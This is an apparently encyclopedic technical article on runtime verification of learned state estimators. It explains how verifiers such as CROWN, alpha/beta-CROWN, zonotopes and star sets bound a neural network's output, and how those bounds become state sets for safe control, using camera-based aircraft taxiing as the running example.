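# Runtime verification of neural-network state estimates: guaranteed output bounds as uncertainty sets for control

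## Learned state estimators and why a single estimate is not enough

Runtime verification of neural-network state estimates is a way of controlling robots, aircraft and other machines that use a neural network to estimate where they are and how they are moving. Ordinarily the controller acts on a single estimate from the network. With runtime verification, it receives a set of states that is proven to contain the true state under certain assumptions, and it searches for a command that is safe for every state in the set. The technique uses programs from neural network verification, a field that developed largely around image classifiers, to bound the network's output over a range of inputs. It combines these with methods from control theory for keeping a machine within limits when its exact state is unknown.

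### The control loop and a running example

A feedback control loop has four parts. The plant is the machine and the physics that moves it. A sensor produces an *observation* of the plant, such as a camera image or a list of distances to landmarks. An estimator turns the observation into an estimate of the plant's state, the few numbers (position, heading, speed) that the controller needs. The controller turns the estimate into a command, the command changes the plant's motion, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. If we ignore noise, the sensor produces the observation y = h(x) from the state x, the estimator computes the estimate x̂ = L(y), and the controller computes the command u = K(x̂) without access to x itself.

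If L is a neural network, it is a *learned state estimator*. Engineers use one when nobody can write L down by hand. For example, no simple formula can compute the distance to a painted line from a camera's tens of thousands of pixel values in all weather.

The running example is an aircraft that taxies along a runway by camera. Boeing built an experimental system for this task, TaxiNet, for a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) describe the system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and from each image a network estimates the aircraft's offset to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller converts these two estimates into a steering angle. Several research groups have since rebuilt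 the task on a smaller scale. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s and shrank each colour image to a grid of 8 × 16 grey values between 0 and 1. The taxiway lines are still visible at this size, and with only 128 inputs the network can be small enough for verification programs to handle quickly.

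### How a shifted estimate moves the aircraft

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the runway centreline. Fremont and colleagues ran over 4,000 simulations with random weather, time of day and starting position, with some starts 8 m off the centreline, and gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When they repeated the failed runs with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, all of them succeeded, so the network's errors alone had caused the failures. Causes of these errors included dim early-morning light and the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the image from shortly after noon. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82% or 83%, depending on how they sampled the images, but the retrained network still failed where another runway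 crosses.

This was an early version of an experimental system. Julian and colleagues tested a network that performed better, at least under ordinary conditions. In 400 simulations the aircraft was on average 0.287 m from the centreline after 20 seconds, and at most 1.015 m. They then used a search program to look for a sequence of image alterations, each limited to a fixed amount per pixel, that would take the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. With a limit of 0.027 the search found none. With a limit of 0.028, about seven grey levels out of 255, it found a sequence that took the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, and with 0.040 it found one that did so in 11. Random noise did much less harm. At a limit of 0.035, with the worst of 5,000 random alterations in place of the computed one, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline. A test programme that only adds random noise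 could therefore pass a control loop that would leave the taxiway under a computed disturbance of the same size. The search at 0.027 also doesn't prove that no such sequence exists at that limit, only that the program didn't find one.

A wrong estimate can steer the aircraft off course even when the controller has no fault. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) uses a version of the task in which the rudder angle in degrees is −0.74 times the estimated offset in metres, minus 0.44 times the estimated heading, with left counted as positive. The runway ends 10 m either side of the centreline. If the aircraft is rolling straight ahead 8 m to the left, a correct estimate gives a rudder angle of −5.9°, which brings it back. An estimate that places it 2 m to the right gives +1.5°, which turns it further left when the runway edge is only 2 m away. If the estimated offset is instead wrong by a constant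 b metres, the aircraft settles where that estimate is zero, which is b metres from the real centreline.

Errors that vary over time can do more damage than constant ones. With changes limited to 0.035 per pixel, Julian and colleagues found that pushing the estimate steadily in one direction did not force the aircraft off the taxiway, but turning it right and then sharply left did. The successful sequences crossed the centreline in the gaps between its painted dashes, where the network was easier to fool. Rober and colleagues drove their aircraft off the runway with changes of only 0.021 per pixel, computed from the network's weights. Their controller differs from the one in the earlier experiment and acts every tenth of a second instead of every second, so the two thresholds need not agree. The amount of pixel change that can be tolerated depends on the particular control loop and cannot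 be determined from the network alone.

### From a point to a set

The estimator receives an observation ỹ. If nothing had disturbed the image, it would have received y. The *perturbation set* is the set of all observations within ε of ỹ in every component. If no pixel of ỹ differs from the same pixel of y by more than ε, this set contains y. For the taxiing images, the set is a box in 128 dimensions.

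A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and such a box and computes *output bounds*, a lower and an upper limit for each component of the estimate. The bounds are *sound* if every observation in the box produces an estimate within them. Testing many images from the box would not establish soundness, because the tests could miss an image whose estimate falls outside the bounds, just as random noise missed the weakness above.

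The estimator is also somewhat wrong on undisturbed images. The *clean-input error bound*, written e, is the largest difference between estimate and true state when the observation is unperturbed, with one value for each component. Widening the output bounds by e on both sides gives the *state set*:

state set = [lower output bound − e, upper output bound + e]

Suppose the network estimates the offset at 6.2 m, the verifier returns output bounds of 4.9 m and 8.1 m, and e is 0.7 m. Because the undisturbed image is in the box, the network's estimate for it would be between 4.9 m and 8.1 m. The true offset is within 0.7 m of that estimate, so it is between 4.2 m and 8.8 m. This derivation does not use the 6.2 m estimate. To be safe, the controller must find a rudder angle that works at 8.8 m as well as at 4.2 m.

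Guaranteed output bounds may be wider than necessary, because computing the exact range of a network's outputs is usually too slow and faster programs return looser bounds. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) calls the trade-off between computing time and *conservatism* inherent to this kind of analysis. Conservatism is any set size or controller caution beyond what the real uncertainty requires.

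The set is only as good as ε and e, and one of them has to account for shadows. Fremont and colleagues stress that the failures they found could easily arise in the real world, "unlike pixel-level adversarial examples". A hard afternoon shadow probably darkens a patch of the image by far more than a few hundredths, so the shadowed image lies well outside a small box around the unshadowed one. A designer can treat the shadow as a perturbation, which requires a very large ε, or as part of an ordinary clean image, in which case e has to cover the network's error on shadowed runways. If the designer does neither, the proof applies only to images without shadows.

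### Other measures of uncertainty

Many networks already output something that looks like a measure of uncertainty. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a network for aircraft taxiing sorts each image into one of 15 combinations of coarse offset and heading, and assigns a probability to each. Slowing the aircraft whenever the highest probability is low would not be a reliable safeguard, because the same weights produce both the answer and the probability, so a disturbance that changes one can also change the other. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) notes that subtle perturbations can produce decisions that are "incorrect (but highly-confident)".

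Another option is to measure the spread of estimates from several trained networks (an ensemble) or from one network with a probability distribution over its weights (a Bayesian neural network). A wide spread is a useful warning, but a narrow spread doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. Everett and colleagues list ensembles among the defences that do well in experiments but often fail against more sophisticated attacks.

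Statistical intervals are a more serious alternative to verified bounds because they come with a guarantee. Conformal prediction uses a network's errors on held-out data to compute a bound that holds with a chosen probability, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it region by region to a small racing car that steers by laser ranging. The guarantee covers how often the bound holds on data like the held-out data, so it does not apply when someone deliberately picks the worst image in the box. The verifier's output bounds hold for every image in the box, however unlikely.

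In practice, the distinction between guaranteed and statistical bounds is less clear. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) considered a laser sensor with Gaussian noise, which no finite box can contain. They widened the box by five standard deviations so that it would contain a reading with probability above 0.999, which made the resulting guarantee probabilistic. The value of e usually depends partly on statistics too. Rober and colleagues, for example, leave it to a calibration stage after training.

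### Before deployment and at runtime

A verifier can run at design time or at runtime. *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes both problems. Design-time verification checks whether the system stays safe forever, for every observation it could meet. Runtime verification takes one observation that has just arrived, with a bound on its error, and checks whether the system stays safe over the next stretch of time.

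Answering the design-time question requires a description of what the camera could show. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce plausible runway images from a given state and joined it to the control network. The combined network takes only a few numbers as input, so existing tools can analyse it, but the proof is then about the generated images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, acknowledge that such a guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the image model is faithful. They still describe verification of camera-based loops as "largely open", but progress is quick. On an emergency-braking benchmark for a car, their procedure decides the entire state space, whereas the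 best earlier verifier left 38% undecided. On the colour version, for which nobody had reported results, it decides over 80%.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, model the estimate as the true state plus any error within fixed bounds, without an image model. They note that the bounds can always be made large enough to contain every error the system will meet. This approach is conservative because a fixed bound that covers the network's largest error, perhaps in a gap between two dashes, also applies on a clearly marked stretch of runway.

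At runtime the camera has already supplied the image, so the verifier can bound the network's output around it without a model of the scene. It examines only a small box around that image, and the resulting bounds are wider where the network is more sensitive. Wang and colleagues expect such local bounds to be much less pessimistic and much easier to compute than a bound for the entire observation space. Rober and colleagues also favor working at runtime because nobody knows before deployment which perturbations an attacker will introduce, which makes them difficult to include in a design-time proof.

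But the current image gives little information about the next one, so a runtime check at the start of the taxiway cannot guarantee that a safe command will exist at the far end. Wang and colleagues add that if the controller uses the current local bound to plan several steps ahead, someone has to verify that the later observations stay inside the region for which the verifier computed that bound. The check must also finish within one control step. Because the incoming image comes without a true state, e cannot be computed from it, and every runtime state set depends on work done beforehand. As a partial safeguard, Yang and Rinard's method keeps the boxes of images that it covered before deployment and can flag any runtime image that falls outside all of them.

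### A short history

In 2019 Yang and Rinard divided the possible positions of a camera over a road into 960,000 small cells and computed an upper bound on a network's error in each. The computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors and ran entirely offline. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and its longer successor by Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) ran the verifier while the agent was operating. For each available action, the verifier computed a guaranteed lower limit on the action's value over all observations within ε, and the agent took the action with the highest limit. The method did not pass a set of states to a separate controller. Wang and colleagues (2021) used a perception network's output bounds as a bound on the state error, then used that bound to compute where the system could go next. They assumed that the network makes no error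 on clean input, and they demonstrated the two parts separately, one on a network that reads handwritten digits and the other on an electric motor. GUARDIAN, which Rober, Rose and How submitted in February 2026, combines the two parts in one loop. At every step it adds e to the output bounds and sends the resulting state set to a *safety filter*, which passes a command on if it is provably safe and replaces it otherwise.

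## How a verifier bounds a network's output

A trained network is a fixed sequence of simple operations. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector c, which gives one number z for each neuron in the layer. It then applies an activation function to each z separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer of a state estimator usually has no activation function, so that the estimate can be negative. A verifier starts from the whole perturbation set instead of one observation and computes the range of values possible at each layer.

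A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the methods differ:

L(y) = ReLU(y + 1) − ReLU(y), with y in [−1, 1]

The perturbation set around the observation ỹ = 0 with ε = 1 is the interval [−1, 1]. When y is below 0, the second term is zero and the output is y + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. Above 0, the two terms grow at the same rate, so the output stays at 1. The true range is [0, 1]. A network that takes a 128-pixel image has too many inputs to graph, so a verifier has to derive bounds on the output from the weights.

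### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method tracks one lower and one upper limit for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer's weights then turn these into

new centre = Wμ + c
new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The signs drop out because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction pushes the neuron furthest. ReLU never decreases when its input grows, so the verifier can simply apply it to the two limits. The same holds for other increasing activation functions, such as tanh. The verifier repeats this for each layer, and the whole computation costs about as much as evaluating the network twice.

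In the example, the input y has centre 0 and radius 1. The first neuron receives y + 1, which lies in [0, 2], and the second receives y, which lies in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, the intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The output is the first minus the second, so its lower limit is 0 − 1 = −1 and its upper limit is 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound but three times as wide as the true range.

An output of 2 would require the first neuron to be at 2, which happens only at y = 1, and the second to be at 0, which happens only when y is 0 or less, so no observation can produce it. The method allows every combination of values from the two intervals because it ignores the neurons' shared dependence on y. In a camera network, all the hidden neurons depend on the same pixels, and the error recurs at each layer. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that interval bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks,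 and they got their good results with networks they trained to have tight bounds.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep the dependence on y by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, which GUARDIAN uses.

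The weights of a layer are already linear, so only the ReLUs need replacing. Suppose the verifier knows that a neuron's z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing and can be replaced by z. If u is at most 0, its output is always 0. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*: some observations in the perturbation set make z positive and others make it negative. For an unstable neuron CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

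upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)
lower line: αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the end points of the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. For any α in [0, 1], it never rises above the graph, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The gap between the upper line and the graph is largest at z = 0, where it is −lu/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 on [−1, 1] and 0.05 on [−0.1, 0.1], which is why small perturbation sets give much tighter bounds.

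CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper limit, the verifier replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line, because subtracting too little makes the result too large. It then writes each z as a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, collects the terms, and repeats the replacement there. Once it has worked back through the first layer, the limit depends only on y. For a lower limit, the verifier swaps the upper and lower lines.

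The first neuron in the example has z in [0, 2], so ReLU(y + 1) is exactly y + 1. The second is unstable, with an upper line of (y + 1)/2 and a lower line of αy. Substituting gives

L(y) ≤ (y + 1) − αy = (1 − α)y + 1
L(y) ≥ (y + 1) − (y + 1)/2 = y/2 + 1/2

The lower function is smallest at y = −1, where it is 0. The upper function is largest at y = 1, where it is 2 − α. With α = 0, the output bounds are [0, 2]. With α = 1, the two y terms cancel and the bounds are [0, 1], which is the exact range. Interval propagation cannot cancel these terms because it has already replaced y with numbers.

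### The theorem and why it holds

Zhang and colleagues prove the general result, and Rober and colleagues use it at runtime in the following form. For a network L and a box of observations, there are matrices Ψ and Ξ and vectors a and b, all computable from the weights, such that

Ψy + a ≤ L(y) ≤ Ξy + b

for every y in the box and every component of the estimate. In the example with α = 1, Ψ and a are both 1/2, Ξ is 0 and b is 1.

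It is easy to find the extreme values of a linear function over a box, because each component of y can go independently to whichever end raises or lowers the function. For component i of the estimate, the output bounds are

upper: Ξᵢỹ + bᵢ + ε × (sum of the absolute values in row i of Ξ)
lower: Ψᵢỹ + aᵢ − ε × (sum of the absolute values in row i of Ψ)

For a taxiing network that estimates offset and heading, each matrix has two rows and 128 columns. Suppose the coefficients for the upper limit on the offset have an average absolute value of 0.5 m per unit of grey value. With ε = 0.021, the upper limit is then 128 × 0.5 × 0.021 = 1.34 m above the linear function's value at the received image.

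The proof follows the backward pass. Replacing a ReLU with the appropriate line can only raise an upper bound or reduce a lower bound, and rewriting z as its equal expression in terms of the previous layer changes neither. The chain of inequalities therefore holds from the output back to y, provided that the interval [l, u] used to draw each pair of lines contains every value that z can take. For the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives this interval exactly. For later layers, the verifier can treat each neuron as if it were the network's output and run the backward pass from there, using the lines already established for earlier layers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, call this the simplest and tightest way to obtain the intervals. A verifier can also obtain them by interval propagation, which is faster but makes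 the lines looser.

The proof holds however the network was trained, but it assumes exact arithmetic, which a computer only approximates. It also works for any operation that a program can enclose between linear functions. For tanh and sigmoid, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords of the curve as those functions. Li and colleagues add sines, products and many other operations, so a verifier can bound an expression that contains both a network and an aircraft's equations of motion.

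### Choosing the slope

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but some values give much tighter bounds than others. CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on image classifiers by measuring the largest change per pixel for which each method could prove that the label stays the same. CROWN increased this change by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100, on a four-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, and by 26% on a seven-layer network for colour photographs.

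In the running example, u and |l| are both 1, so the rule sets α = 1 and gives the exact range. This is partly luck, because the rule uses only the neuron's own interval, not how the output depends on that neuron. If the perturbation set shrinks slightly to [−1, 0.9], the rule switches to α = 0 and the upper limit becomes 1.9, although α = 1 would still give 1. The rule can also give a looser limit than interval propagation. If the output were ReLU(y) alone, with y in [−1, 1], α = 1 would give a lower limit of −1, whereas interval propagation gives 0. Since both limits are sound, a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

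α-CROWN searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies the method to networks for data transmission, sets out the steps. The verifier starts with some slope for every unstable neuron and computes the output bound. It then calculates how the bound changes with each slope, moves the slopes a small step in the direction that tightens it, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end. In the example the upper limit is 2 − α. Starting from α = 0 with steps of 0.4, the slope goes to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1, and the limit falls from 2 to 1.6, 1.2 and 1.

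Each step requires another backward pass through the network. But every intermediate limit is sound, so a control system can stop the search when time runs out and use the best limit found so far. The slopes can also differ from one limit to another. An estimator of offset and heading has four limits, and the best α for a given neuron may be 1 for the upper limit on the offset but 0 for the lower limit on the heading.

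### Zonotopes and star sets

Another family of methods carries a set of values forward through the network, as interval propagation does, but with a more detailed description than a box. A *zonotope* is a set of points of the form

p + t₁g₁ + t₂g₂ + … + tₖgₖ, with every t between −1 and 1

where p is the centre and each g is a direction in which the set extends. Different neurons can share the same t, which records that they depend on the same part of the input.

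In the example, y is a single variable t, and the two neurons receive 1 + t and t. The first ReLU changes nothing. The usual zonotope rule encloses the second ReLU between two lines of slope 1/2, which replaces its output with t/2 + 1/4 + s/4, where s is a new variable between −1 and 1 that covers the gap between the lines. Subtracting this from 1 + t gives a network output of 3/4 + t/2 − s/4, which ranges over [0, 1.5]. Linear relaxation with α = 1/2 gives the same result.

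A *star set* has the same form, but its variables can be constrained by any set of linear inequalities instead of only lying between −1 and 1. For the second ReLU, the verifier can introduce a variable s and require that s ≥ 0, s ≥ t and s ≤ (t + 1)/2. These inequalities describe the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The output, 1 + t − s, is at most 1 because s ≥ t, and at least 0 because s ≤ (t + 1)/2 and t ≥ −1. The star set therefore gives the exact range [0, 1], and the verifier doesn't have to choose a slope. However, it has to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, to find each limit.

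*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared these representations on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The star method just described proved one safety property for 29 of the networks and a second property for 32, whereas zonotopes proved the first for two networks and the second for one. An exact version of the star method reached a definite result for every network. At each unstable neuron, it splits the set into a part where z is positive and a part where z is negative, so that the ReLU is linear on each part. In the example, this produces one star with t in [−1, 0] and output 1 + t, and another with t in [0, 1] and output 1. The number of stars can double with each unstable neuron, and on the first property the exact version took 26 times as long as the approximate one.

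Tran and colleagues find zonotopes very fast but recommend them mainly for very small input sets. For camera networks, they replace a star set's centre and directions with whole images and call the result an ImageStar. They also use star sets to analyse a feedback loop. If the plant's state and the controller's command are functions of the same variables, the analysis keeps the relation between them from one step to the next. A box around the two would include combinations that never occur, such as a large offset to the left with a command the controller issues only on the right. Likewise, an estimator's output bounds include the largest offset with the largest heading even if no image in the perturbation set produces both.

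### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

If the sign of z is fixed for every unstable neuron, the network is linear and a linear program can find its extreme values. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. An exact method doesn't have to try every combination, but there is strong reason to doubt that any such method can always avoid exponential growth.

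Computing the exact upper limit of a ReLU network's output is hard because a small network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The condition above becomes min(1, x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃), which equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). The network adds these terms for all the conditions, then subtracts x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. The subtracted expression is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it penalises inputs that are neither true nor false. The network's maximum over the box of inputs then equals the number of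 conditions if some assignment satisfies them all, and is smaller otherwise. A program that could always compute this maximum quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

Problems at least as hard as these are *NP-hard*. The result concerns the worst case, and a particular estimator with few unstable neurons may be easy to verify. But Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours to find the smallest perturbation that changes the answer of a network with only 300 neurons. CROWN computes bounds that may be loose, which lets its running time grow polynomially, as the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer.

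Searching for the worst observation is also fast, but it is not sound. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight for which a strong 200-step gradient-based search with ten restarts found no perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel that changed the label. An exhaustive search within the same limit found one that made the network classify the image as a two. For a state estimator, such a search gives values that the output can certainly reach, so the true extremes lie between these values and the verifier's bounds.

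### Branch and bound

If time allows, a verifier can narrow that gap by splitting the perturbation set into parts, bounding the output on each, and taking the smallest lower limit and the largest upper limit. If we split the example at y = 0, interval propagation gives [0, 1] on the left half and [0, 2] on the right, which tightens the output bounds from [−1, 2] to [0, 2]. Four equal parts give [0, 1.5], and each further halving of the parts halves the remaining excess. Linear relaxation gives exact bounds after the first split, because the second neuron has a fixed sign on each half and no ReLU needs replacing.

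Everett describes a method that first evaluates the network at random inputs to find where further splitting could help. In the example, samples at −1, 0 and 0.5 give outputs of 0, 1 and 1, so the true range includes 0 and 1. The interval bounds on the left half already lie between these values, so splitting that half again cannot improve the overall result, and the verifier can focus on the right half.

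A verifier that splits the input also has to choose which component to cut. Li and colleagues give two rules: cut the longest edge of the box, or cut the edge with the largest product of its length and the magnitude of its coefficient in the linear bound. If every pixel has the same ε, the box starts with 128 equal edges, so the first rule does not determine which one to cut. The second rule selects the pixel with the most influence on the bound. Even so, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2¹²⁸ boxes, so a verifier for images cannot get far by splitting the input alone.

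The verifier can instead split on the signs of unstable neurons. *Fast and Complete* (2020) combined this kind of search with linear bounds tightened by gradient steps, and ran many parts in parallel. Fixing a neuron's sign makes its ReLU linear, but it also restricts the input, and the verifier needs to use that restriction. In the example, suppose the second neuron's z, which equals y here, is at most 0. The output is then y + 1. Maximizing y + 1 over the original box gives 2 at y = 1, which violates the condition y ≤ 0.

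β-CROWN, from *Beta-CROWN* (2021), deals with this by adding a penalty term. For any β ≥ 0, the term −βy is never negative when y ≤ 0, so (1 − β)y + 1 is still an upper limit in this case. Its maximum over the whole box is 1 + |1 − β|, which is 2 for β = 0 and 1 for β = 1. In the other case, y ≥ 0, the output is exactly 1. Together the two cases give the exact upper limit. Here the verifier could have cut the box at 0 instead, but in a deeper network the condition on a hidden neuron divides the set of images along a boundary that no box follows.

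Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust β by gradient steps together with the slopes α. In the *Beta-CROWN* tests, optimising both gave the best results, and β made the larger difference. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that the β term also removes the need for a linear program in each case, which lets a graphics processor bound thousands of cases at once. With unlimited time, the search settles any question about the output. If it stops earlier, the bounds it has reached are still sound.

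### Extreme values instead of a yes or no

Everett explains that for a classifier with n labels, the verifier checks n − 1 differences, each between the score of the original label and the score of another. If every difference stays positive over the perturbation set, the label cannot change and the verifier returns yes. For an estimator with n outputs, the verifier returns a set, which it finds by solving 2n optimisation problems, a minimum and a maximum for each output, so an estimator of offset and heading requires four.

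A loose bound often does no harm to a classifier. In the example, the interval bounds [−1, 2] would be enough to prove that the output always stays above −1.5, just as the exact range would. An estimator has no such threshold. If the output were an offset in metres, interval propagation would add a metre to each side of the state set, and the controller would have to allow for both. Branch and bound on a yes-or-no question can discard a part as soon as its bound has the right sign, and it finishes when no parts are left. The search for an extreme value has no such natural end. Li and colleagues compare each part's bound with the best value found by a gradient search. When looking for a minimum, the verifier can discard every part whose lower limit is above that value. The difference between that value and the smallest remaining lower limit is the most conservatism the verifier itself could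 still be adding.

A tool that only returns yes or no can still produce output bounds if it is run repeatedly. A program can check whether the offset stays below 8 m for every image in the set, then try 7 m or 9 m depending on the result, and keep halving the interval that contains the limit. Ten checks narrow a 10 m range to about 1 cm, provided the tool decides each one.

If a controller needs only a combination of the estimates, the verifier can bound that combination directly. In GUARDIAN's taxiing task, adding the rudder formula to the network as a final layer lets related errors in the two estimates cancel. Gowal and colleagues do the same with the difference between two labels' scores. But GUARDIAN's safety filter needs separate bounds on each estimate, because it depends on where the aircraft might be.

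### What current tools return

| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | A lower and an upper limit for each output, or the matrices and vectors of the linear bounds. It can also bound the network's derivatives. |
| α,β-CROWN | Output bounds, a verdict on a property (verified, falsified or unknown), or the best value found for an objective and the input that attains it. |
| jax_verify | Lower and upper limits on the outputs. GUARDIAN uses it at runtime. |
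| NNV | The set of reachable outputs as stars, zonotopes or other shapes, and a verdict if the user states a property. |
| CORA | The set of states that a plant can reach, as zonotopes. NNV uses it for plants with nonlinear dynamics. |

auto_LiRPA is the library that propagates linear bounds inside α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound. Li and colleagues wrote their 2026 tutorial to show control engineers how to use the combination. The user writes the network, with any equations around it, as a program in the PyTorch library, and gives a box of inputs. The function `compute_bounds` returns the output bounds, and with one extra setting it also returns Ψ, a, Ξ and b. By default it keeps refining the bounds for up to 360 seconds, which is useless in a control loop that runs ten times a second. Limiting it to one iteration switches off branch and bound and returns the plain CROWN bounds.

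A second function, `minimize`, searches for the minimum of an offset and returns the value at an actual input. If the search ends before it has closed the gap, the true minimum may be lower, and a state set built from the returned value would not be sound. The third function, `verify`, first runs a gradient search for a counterexample, then tries a single bounding pass, and uses branch and bound only if neither gives an answer. An "unknown" result means that time ran out before `verify` could determine whether the property holds.

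The approximate methods in the 2020 version of NNV, a Matlab toolbox, are similarly conservative. They can prove a property but cannot refute it, because the computed set may include outputs that never occur. If the proof fails, NNV simulates random inputs. It reports the system as unsafe if one of them violates the property, and otherwise reaches no verdict. Its exact star method returns every input that causes a violation. A designer can build a state set from NNV's results without using the verdict, by taking the smallest and largest value of each component over the reachable set.

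## From output bounds to a set that contains the true state

Output bounds apply to the network's estimate, but the controller has to keep the aircraft itself on the runway. A short proof with three premises connects the bounds to the aircraft's true state. Most of the practical difficulty is in making those premises true for a real camera and computer.

### The containment argument

As before, x is the true state, y the unperturbed observation and ỹ the received one. The premises are:

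1. Every component of y is within ε of the same component of ỹ.
2. The output bounds are sound for all observations within ε of ỹ.
3. The estimate L(y) from the unperturbed observation differs from x by at most e in each component.

Premise 1 puts y in the perturbation set, premise 2 puts L(y) between the output bounds, and premise 3 puts x within e of L(y). Therefore

lower output bound − e ≤ x ≤ upper output bound + e

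The proof does not use the estimate the network computes from ỹ, so the set remains valid even if an attack moves that estimate by several metres.

If any one of the premises fails, the state set may not contain the true state. In the taxiing example, the output bounds are 4.9 m and 8.1 m, and the state set runs from 4.2 m to 8.8 m. If glare has changed part of the image by more than ε, the clean image lies outside the box. The network's estimate for it could then be 9.5 m, and the true offset could be 10.2 m, which is beyond the runway edge. If the clean image is in the box but the verifier's bounds are wrong, the estimate for the clean image could be 8.6 m, above the reported upper bound, and the true offset could be 9.3 m. If the box and the bounds are both correct but the network errs by 3 m on clean images where another runway crosses, the true offset could be 11.1 m. In each case the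 controller receives the same state set, with no sign that it is invalid.

Either e or ε has to cover ordinary sensor noise, such as shadows. If e was measured on images with this noise, e already covers it. If e comes from noise-free images, ε has to cover it. Counting the noise in both makes the set larger than necessary.

If an estimator uses past observations, the limit has to hold for those as well. In one of GUARDIAN's test cases, a vehicle measures its distance to four landmarks, and the network takes the last three rounds of measurements as input, so the box has 12 dimensions. One distance that is wrong by more than ε can invalidate the state set for three steps in a row, until that measurement is no longer part of the network's input.

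### A worked example in one dimension

Rober and colleagues include an example that is small enough to check by hand. The state x is a single number, and the sensor and the estimator are

y = −¼ log(4/(x + 3) − 1)
L(y) = 4 sigmoid(4y) − 3, where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The first formula appears in their paper without the leading minus sign, which would make L(y) equal to −2 − x. With the minus sign, L(y) = x, so the estimator is exact on clean observations and e = 0. The sensor error is at most ε = 0.1.

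L increases with y, so its minimum and maximum over the perturbation set are at the endpoints. If the estimate is 0.95, the received observation is 1.092 and the clean observation is between 0.992 and 1.192. Applying L to these endpoints gives a state set from 0.926 to 0.966. If the estimate is −0.95, the received observation is 0.0125, the clean observation is between −0.0875 and 0.1125, and the state set runs from −1.346 to −0.557. The same sensor error produces a set about twenty times as wide because the slope of L is about 4 at the lower estimate and only 0.2 at the higher one.

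Without a runtime verifier, a designer could use the estimator's *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input. Here it is 4, so a sensor error of 0.1 can never move the estimate by more than 0.4. That gives a set of width 0.8 everywhere:

| Estimate | State set from verified bounds | State set from a fixed radius of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.926 to 0.966 | 0.55 to 1.35 |
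| 0 | −0.328 to 0.269 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| −0.95 | −1.346 to −0.557 | −1.35 to −0.55 |

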